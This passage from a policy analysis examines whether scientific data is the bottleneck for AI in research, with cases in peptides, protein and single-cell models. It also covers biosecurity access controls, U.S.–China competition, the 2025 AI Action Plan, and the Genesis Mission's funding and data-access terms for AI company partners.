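The case for this spending assumes, as many researchers do, that data is what holds AI back in science. AI4Science's *Dataset Proposal Competition* (2025) required entrants to explain why their dataset was "the bottleneck". AlphaFold is the usual evidence, but protein structure had advantages that other problems may lack.

Kalil attributes part of AlphaFold's success to what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method. In this method, everyone works on one precisely defined problem with the same public data, and a numerical score ranks the results. Protein structure prediction suited the method well because most proteins in the archive have one main fold and CASP provided a blind test.

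The AlphaFold precedent fits peptides less well. Whether a peptide kills bacteria depends on the strain, the dose and the liquid the bacteria grow in. A useful drug must also spare human cells and survive in the body, so a model has several targets, which may conflict. AlphaFold could draw on related proteins from other species, but a newly invented peptide has no relatives. No peptide contest has the standing of CASP, either.

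DeBenedictis has proposed that a common task should also let organizers generate new data on demand. Peptides do have an advantage here, because making one is far cheaper than working out a protein structure. An NIH program could fix the bacterial strains and test conditions and hold back some results for a blind contest. IFP's plan doesn't include such a contest, though it would cost little to add.

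Researchers have also found active peptides with the limited data they have. Santos-Júnior, Torres and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to search genetic data from microbes around the world and predicted nearly a million antimicrobial peptides. They tested 100, and 79 were active in the laboratory, 63 of them against disease-causing bacteria. A new database would therefore probably help more by recording toxicity and stability than by adding another million tests of whether a peptide kills bacteria.

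### Whether more data has improved models

DeBenedictis helped run one of the more direct tests. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models, each trained on a different yearly snapshot of a public database of protein sequences, from 2011 to 2024. The models ranked mutated proteins by how well they work, and the researchers checked the rankings against 213 sets of laboratory measurements. A score of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean the ranking had no relation to the measurements.

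Adding sequences didn't consistently improve performance. It fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database grew by a billion sequences, many of which closely resembled proteins already there. The best model averaged only 0.38. Laboratory measurements helped much more. When the researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to 10 percent of the measurements for a protein, the score rose to 0.52, and with 80 percent it reached about 0.675.

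Those last two scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because mutations at the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and the test data, so the model could partly memorize which positions matter. Performance still improved with more measurements when the researchers kept each position in only one of the two sets. In a separate test on one well-studied enzyme, training on a single experiment predicted later experiments about as well as a decade of added sequences did. But the experiments covered nearly the same mutations, so this result partly reflects laboratories getting similar answers when they repeated the work.

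Spinner and colleagues concluded that the field needs targeted collection of new data. The Align Foundation, which runs such projects, employed all three and funded the work, but the results support the conclusion. They also suggest that a dataset shouldn't be judged by its size, since adding a billion sequences helped less than adding a modest number of relevant measurements.

Research is less settled on single-cell models, which train on records of which genes are active in each of millions of cells. The developers of one such model, Geneformer, reported that larger and more varied training sets had consistently improved it. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, they expanded its training data from about 30 million to 104 million cells. But an independent test, *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation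 models*, found that without further training, Geneformer and a rival, scGPT, were generally worse than much simpler methods at grouping cells by type. One of those methods just picks out the genes whose activity varies most.

As late as February 2026, *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) noted that researchers had barely studied how these models improve with size and data. At least six papers on the subject appeared between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and their findings conflict. Some found that extra data soon stopped helping. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) attributes this to models too small to benefit from more data, and points out that none of those studies varied model size and data independently. Until someone does this across a wide range of sizes, researchers can't tell whether a plateau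 is caused by the data or the model.

The kind of data may matter more than the amount. *CellxPert* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is a lack of good data, especially from experiments that switch genes off and record what happens. Observing millions of undisturbed cells shows which genes are active together, but not which gene controls the other. Existing archives consist mostly of such observations, so this is a fairly strong argument for new experiments.

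The returns from adding data can also diminish. *Evaluating Vision and Pathology Foundation Models for Computational Pathology* compared models trained on images of tissue slides. Those trained on 100,000 to a million slides did significantly better than those trained on fewer, but models trained on more than a million did no better than this middle group. The models also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the data.

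Materials science is a partly different case, because researchers can calculate many properties of a crystal from quantum mechanics. In 2024 Meta released more than 110 million such calculations to train AI models. These calculations don't show whether anyone can make a material or how it will behave outside a simulation. IFP has separately proposed robotic laboratories to gather that information.

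In mathematics, AI systems proved major conjectures in 2026 without any new measurements. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try many approaches and learn which ones work. A computer can also determine who won a game, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo, by playing only against itself. IFP nevertheless cites the 30 million human moves used to train AlphaGo as evidence that machine learning needs big data. A computer can't check in the same way whether a peptide damages kidney cells. The claim that data is the bottleneck therefore applies to experimental science, and even there it holds better for well-chosen measurements than for data in general.

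### The biosecurity objection

A model that learns from biological data how to make a protein or a virus more useful to medicine might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, a risk that data on alloys mostly doesn't carry. IFP acknowledged in its June response that AI able to speed up medical research could also help engineer biological weapons.

The FAS memo proposes letting the database's host restrict some users' access to some data. Experts from several fields would set standards for each type of data and revise them periodically, and export controls would also apply. These limits are sensible, but they make the proposal less open than its title suggests, and the memo doesn't specify which data would need protection or who would settle disputes. Reinhardt would exclude the most dangerous research, vet users, and test models and datasets for weapons-related risks before release.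 IFP still concedes in that essay that "there is no airtight way" to expand scientific capabilities without also helping people who would misuse them.

In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed grading biological data by how much it could add to dangerous capabilities in AI, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for more hazardous microbes. Most data would stay open, with controls on only a narrow set. This would work better for new datasets than for old ones, because a funder can assign the grade before collection begins, whereas copies of existing public archives are already on computers all over the world.

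## Whether open data helps the United States against its rivals

Foreign copies of public archives also complicate the argument that scientific data will help the United States stay ahead of China. Advocates expect that whichever country first uses AI widely in science will gain a lead that others will struggle to close. In IFP's *Launch Sequence* collection, Jason Kelly, who runs Ginkgo Bioworks, predicted "permanent gains to the first mover". His company builds automated laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in the policy. Daniel Correa of the Federation of American Scientists warned in the same collection that someone else may get the advantage if Americans don't harness AI for science.

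The White House treats federal data as part of the country's advantage over its rivals. In the 2025 executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, President Trump called the government's scientific datasets "the world's largest collection of such datasets". Four months earlier, the administration had complained in its AI Action Plan that other countries, including adversaries, "have raced ahead of us" in amassing scientific data. Both could be true if the American collection is larger but others are growing faster, though neither document includes measurements of size or growth.

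A lead could last if good models helped scientists choose better experiments, and the results improved the models. This is plausible for a company that keeps its results secret, but less so for a country whose scientists publish theirs. After DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, the Chinese company ByteDance trained an open reproduction of it, called Protenix, on the same public archive of protein structures. Calling the lead permanent therefore overstates it, but a head start of a year or two can still be valuable, because the leader can file the first patents and win the first customers.

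The country that pays for the data also may not be the first to use it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts publishes ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind all trained forecasting models on it before the Centre put its own AI model into regular service in 2025. The Centre benefited because it could learn from the companies' published methods, but it had no exclusive advantage.

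### If rivals can download the data too

The Institute for Progress acknowledged in its March 2025 filing that open datasets "will also benefit non-US developers". It was discussing how to support American open source AI, not scientific archives in particular, but the point applies to any file that anyone can download. IFP proposed to help American developers in other ways, by making their models more reliable so that customers would stay with them, and by offering prizes that only Americans could win.

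One reply is that Americans can use the data sooner and better because they have more computing power. IFP indirectly supported this in its filing when it called access to AI chips the largest American advantage over China. The Foundation for American Innovation took a similar position, asking for open licenses on federally funded data but also for tighter controls on chips and a push to sell American AI systems abroad while the country still has a head start.

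Relying on an advantage in computing power works best when using the data takes an enormous amount of computing, and many scientific models don't need that much. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Huawei trained its weather model on 192 Nvidia chips of a type first sold in 2017. Restrictions on the newest chips would have stopped neither project. Such restrictions matter more for the largest general-purpose models, which can read the literature and plan experiments in many fields. Relying on computing power also means giving up the claim that the data itself is an asset rivals lack.

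Other advocates can answer that the scientific gain is worth having even if China benefits too. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for biology fits this view because it would put most of the results into a permanent public database. If a laboratory in Shanghai used IFP's proposed peptide data to find a new antibiotic, the drug would also work in American patients. Open archives also attract foreign contributions. In early 2020, a Shanghai team deposited the first structure of the coronavirus's main protease, the enzyme that Pfizer's drug Paxlovid blocks, and researchers everywhere could download it.

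The argument that all countries gain from open data is persuasive for medicine and weather forecasting, but much weaker for jet-engine alloys or nuclear materials, where a rival's progress can hurt the United States. Advocates who make this argument also have to stop promising an edge over China, which may be the promise that appeals most to members of Congress who care mainly about defense.

The remaining option is to control who gets the data. FAS recommended this for health records and hazardous biological data, and Trask and Strahm's attribution-based control is a technical way to do it. The government already limits access to some data by country. Since April 2025, the National Institutes of Health has barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its restricted databases of human genetic and health information.

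Controlled access can preserve a U.S. advantage, though it shuts out some of the unexpected users who make open archives productive. It can also fail, since a partner might pass on a copy of the data or publish a model trained on it. Foreign users of that model would get part of the benefit without access to the data.

FAI's call for exclusive American access to foreign datasets is hard to reconcile with its support for open data at home. If other governments did the same, American researchers could lose access to collections such as ERA5.

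### What the Action Plan asked for

The White House mostly chose controlled access, though it gave researchers some encouragement to publish. Its July 2025 Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommended that agencies require federally funded researchers to disclose the nonproprietary, nonsensitive datasets that AI models use in their work. This requirement would be much narrower than FAI's proposal to put an open license on every dataset the government pays for, because researchers who don't use AI would have nothing to disclose.

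The plan also proposed that grant reviewers consider the impact of datasets applicants had produced with earlier awards. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that scientists get little credit for sharing. If two biologists submitted equally good proposals for the same grant, the one who had published a dataset that 50 other groups now use would have an advantage. The rule would cost little to implement, although it would favor established scientists, who have more past datasets to cite than newcomers.

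The plan directed a White House committee to recommend minimum quality standards for biological, chemical, physical and materials data that developers use to train models. It also suggested exploring a program to sequence the genomes of organisms on federal land, which would create new data.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Energy Department would set up secure computing environments where approved users could run AI on restricted records. An online portal would direct the public and agencies to such projects. *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025) notes that these environments were already part of the vision for the National Secure Data Service, an NSF demonstration project. The White House also promised regulations under a 2018 law to make it easier for statistical agencies to obtain other agencies' data.

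FAI read the plan as a call to open federal scientific datasets to AI training, but that goes further than the plan does. Its data provisions would press grantees to share data and give approved users access to restricted records, but they don't instruct agencies to publish the scientific data they already hold.

### The Genesis Mission

The administration's largest project for using that data is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025. The Energy Department leads it because its 17 national laboratories have some of the country's most powerful supercomputers and decades of records from particle accelerators, reactors and other equipment. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. The American Science Acceleration Project, a bipartisan effort in Congress, aims for a tenfold acceleration by 2030.

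The order required the department to build a shared platform of computers, AI models, robotic laboratories and data. Officials had 120 days, until late March 2026, to choose the first datasets and models and to plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and approved companies. They had 270 days, until August, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), issued 11 days before the order, asked how to form a consortium of laboratories and companies. The consortium would clean and organize the laboratories' data, then use it to develop AI models for science and engineering. A budget law passed that July had provided for the project.

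The RFI required the consortium to provide its models to the scientific community but did not require it to provide the data. It excluded organizations that the law lists as security concerns. Officials asked whether companies should have to deploy new models in the United States first and then share them with allies. They also asked how companies could train on sensitive records without exposing them, and whether to gather data in one place or leave it at each laboratory.

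Advocates generally welcomed Genesis. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation said it would make AI for science "a whole-of-government priority", according to Nextgov's *White House launches Genesis Mission to spur AI with federal assets* (2025). In 2026, IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* supported more money for the program but urged the department to focus on fewer problems. The order had compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, and IFP pointed out that that project had one goal while Genesis had 26, a number that rose to 33 by November.

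IFP also thought the department should keep producing datasets, because few others own comparable equipment, but be more selective about building AI models, where companies are ahead. One of the 26 challenges is to digitize eight decades of paper nuclear records. These are the kind of neglected federal data that advocates talk about, though some are presumably too dangerous to publish.

### What Genesis has done, and who paid for it

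In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that the program had selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The number of projects rose to 297 in October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

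The $5 billion is a total for several agencies, so it would be a mistake to divide it by the number of projects. The competition that drew the 5,000 applications offered only $293 million, or about $1 million for each of the 278 projects if it paid for all of them.

The Department of Energy's anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), reports 369 participating institutions and a new supercomputer, Lux, which the department brought online in less than a year. One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion electric-grid scenarios in a day. These are mostly measures of activity, and after one year it is too early to expect good evidence that American science has become more productive.

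Companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, according to the same fact sheet. In July the department had put partner commitments at more than $800 million. These contributions help scientists who can't afford to buy the tools and computing themselves, but they aren't cash. If a company values a donation at the price it charges customers, the donation probably costs the company much less than that.

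Reports have also said that the department diverted money from other research to Genesis. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the program, disputed them in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The money had to come from Congress or existing budgets because an executive order can't provide new funding, as LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, noted when Trump signed the Genesis order.

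IFP says most of the funding for the platform and the scientific challenges came from the department's regular appropriations. According to IFP's figures, the department had awarded $320 million for the platform by early July and offered another $294 million for the challenges, $614 million in all. The 2025 budget law supplied $265 million for AI, including $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Even if all $265 million went to these two efforts, at least $349 million, or 57 percent, had to come from elsewhere.

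That doesn't prove the department diverted money from other research, because some of the money supported AI projects it was already running. But regular budget money spent on a new Genesis project can't also pay for an unrelated physics experiment. Outsiders can't tell how much other research lost without knowing what each office would have funded otherwise.

For 2027, the administration asked Congress for $7.14 billion for the Department of Energy's Office of Science, a cut of $1.1 billion, as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. It also requested $1.2 billion, slightly more than the cut, for a new office of AI and quantum technology, which would support Genesis. Observers had already told the journalist Adrian Cho that the Office of Science could shrink as the department turned to AI.

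Congress doesn't have to fund the new office. A House subcommittee left out the money, and the Senate was still considering it in July. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported in late November that Gil had been making the case to lawmakers for months.

The cuts also weaken the competitiveness argument, because a government that pays for fewer experiments will have less new data to train AI on. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Yuqing Liu, 2026) reports that the administration presents Genesis as part of a contest with China while the agencies leading the work face large reductions. On the day Kratsios announced the $5 billion, he also said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific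 research*).

### Who can train on the data

The most open federal collections were already public before the Genesis order. The Protein Data Bank waives its rights in its structures, so a company in any country can train on them for free and sell the resulting model. NASA's Earth observations are also free to download. The order put open data on the same platform as restricted and proprietary data, but left access to each kind subject to existing law.

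The laboratories' restricted data is available only to partners. At least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed memorandums of understanding with the department by July. IFP describes an exchange in which members contribute computing, expertise or other support and get access to the department's data and facilities. Such a memorandum usually isn't a binding contract, so a company would normally need a further agreement to train on a particular dataset.

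For those agreements, the order requires the department to vet users, apply uniform security rules and ensure that outside partners comply with privacy, secrecy and export-control laws. The department must also write standard data-use agreements and decide who owns inventions made with the platform. The order leaves the commercial terms open, such as whether a company may put a model trained on federal data into a paid product or must delete the data afterward. In its RFI, the department asked companies which data rights would suit them and invited new wording for its standard clauses.

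The public may get more from the models than from the data. The Department of Energy began taking applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, according to its regularly updated web page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Open models would let scientists outside the consortium benefit from what partners learned, but, as with open data, foreign laboratories could download them too.

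Congress could widen access. In its March 2026 framework for AI legislation, the White House asked lawmakers to fund AI-ready federal datasets for industry and academia. This is closer than Genesis to what the think tanks wanted, although data prepared for companies and universities isn't necessarily open to everyone. A Senate bill, the AI-Ready Data Act (S. 4098), deals with the same subject. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

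### Whether taxpayers would subsidize AI companies

All of these arrangements could subsidize some of the world's richest companies. Taxpayers pay for an experiment and then for cleaning the results. An AI company could use those results to improve a product and sell it to the laboratory that ran the experiment.

IFP argues that federal scientists need to partner with private laboratories, which are ahead in applying AI to research and have more computing power, and that the government would fall further behind on its own. But it says the partnerships should let public researchers use private resources and learn from industry's experts, "rather than simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry". It also recommends hiring full-time staff who know how to negotiate such agreements.

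The government is getting something in return for its data through the partners' $2.5 billion, but it is unclear whether the exchange is fair because nobody has put a comparable price on the data. Free access to a company's AI tools can also turn researchers into future customers. The public would benefit more if partners had to return the cleaned datasets to the government and publish the models they trained on them.

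Open access makes the subsidy less of a favor to particular firms. The National Weather Service gives its observations and forecasts to everyone, so a start-up that sells a weather app can use them on the same terms as a large competitor, but foreign companies can use them too. Restricting data to approved American partners reduces the help to rivals but gives those partners an advantage over other American companies. FAI's idea of licensing some government data to AI developers could bring in revenue, but a fee high enough to matter to OpenAI would probably exclude most start-ups and university laboratories.
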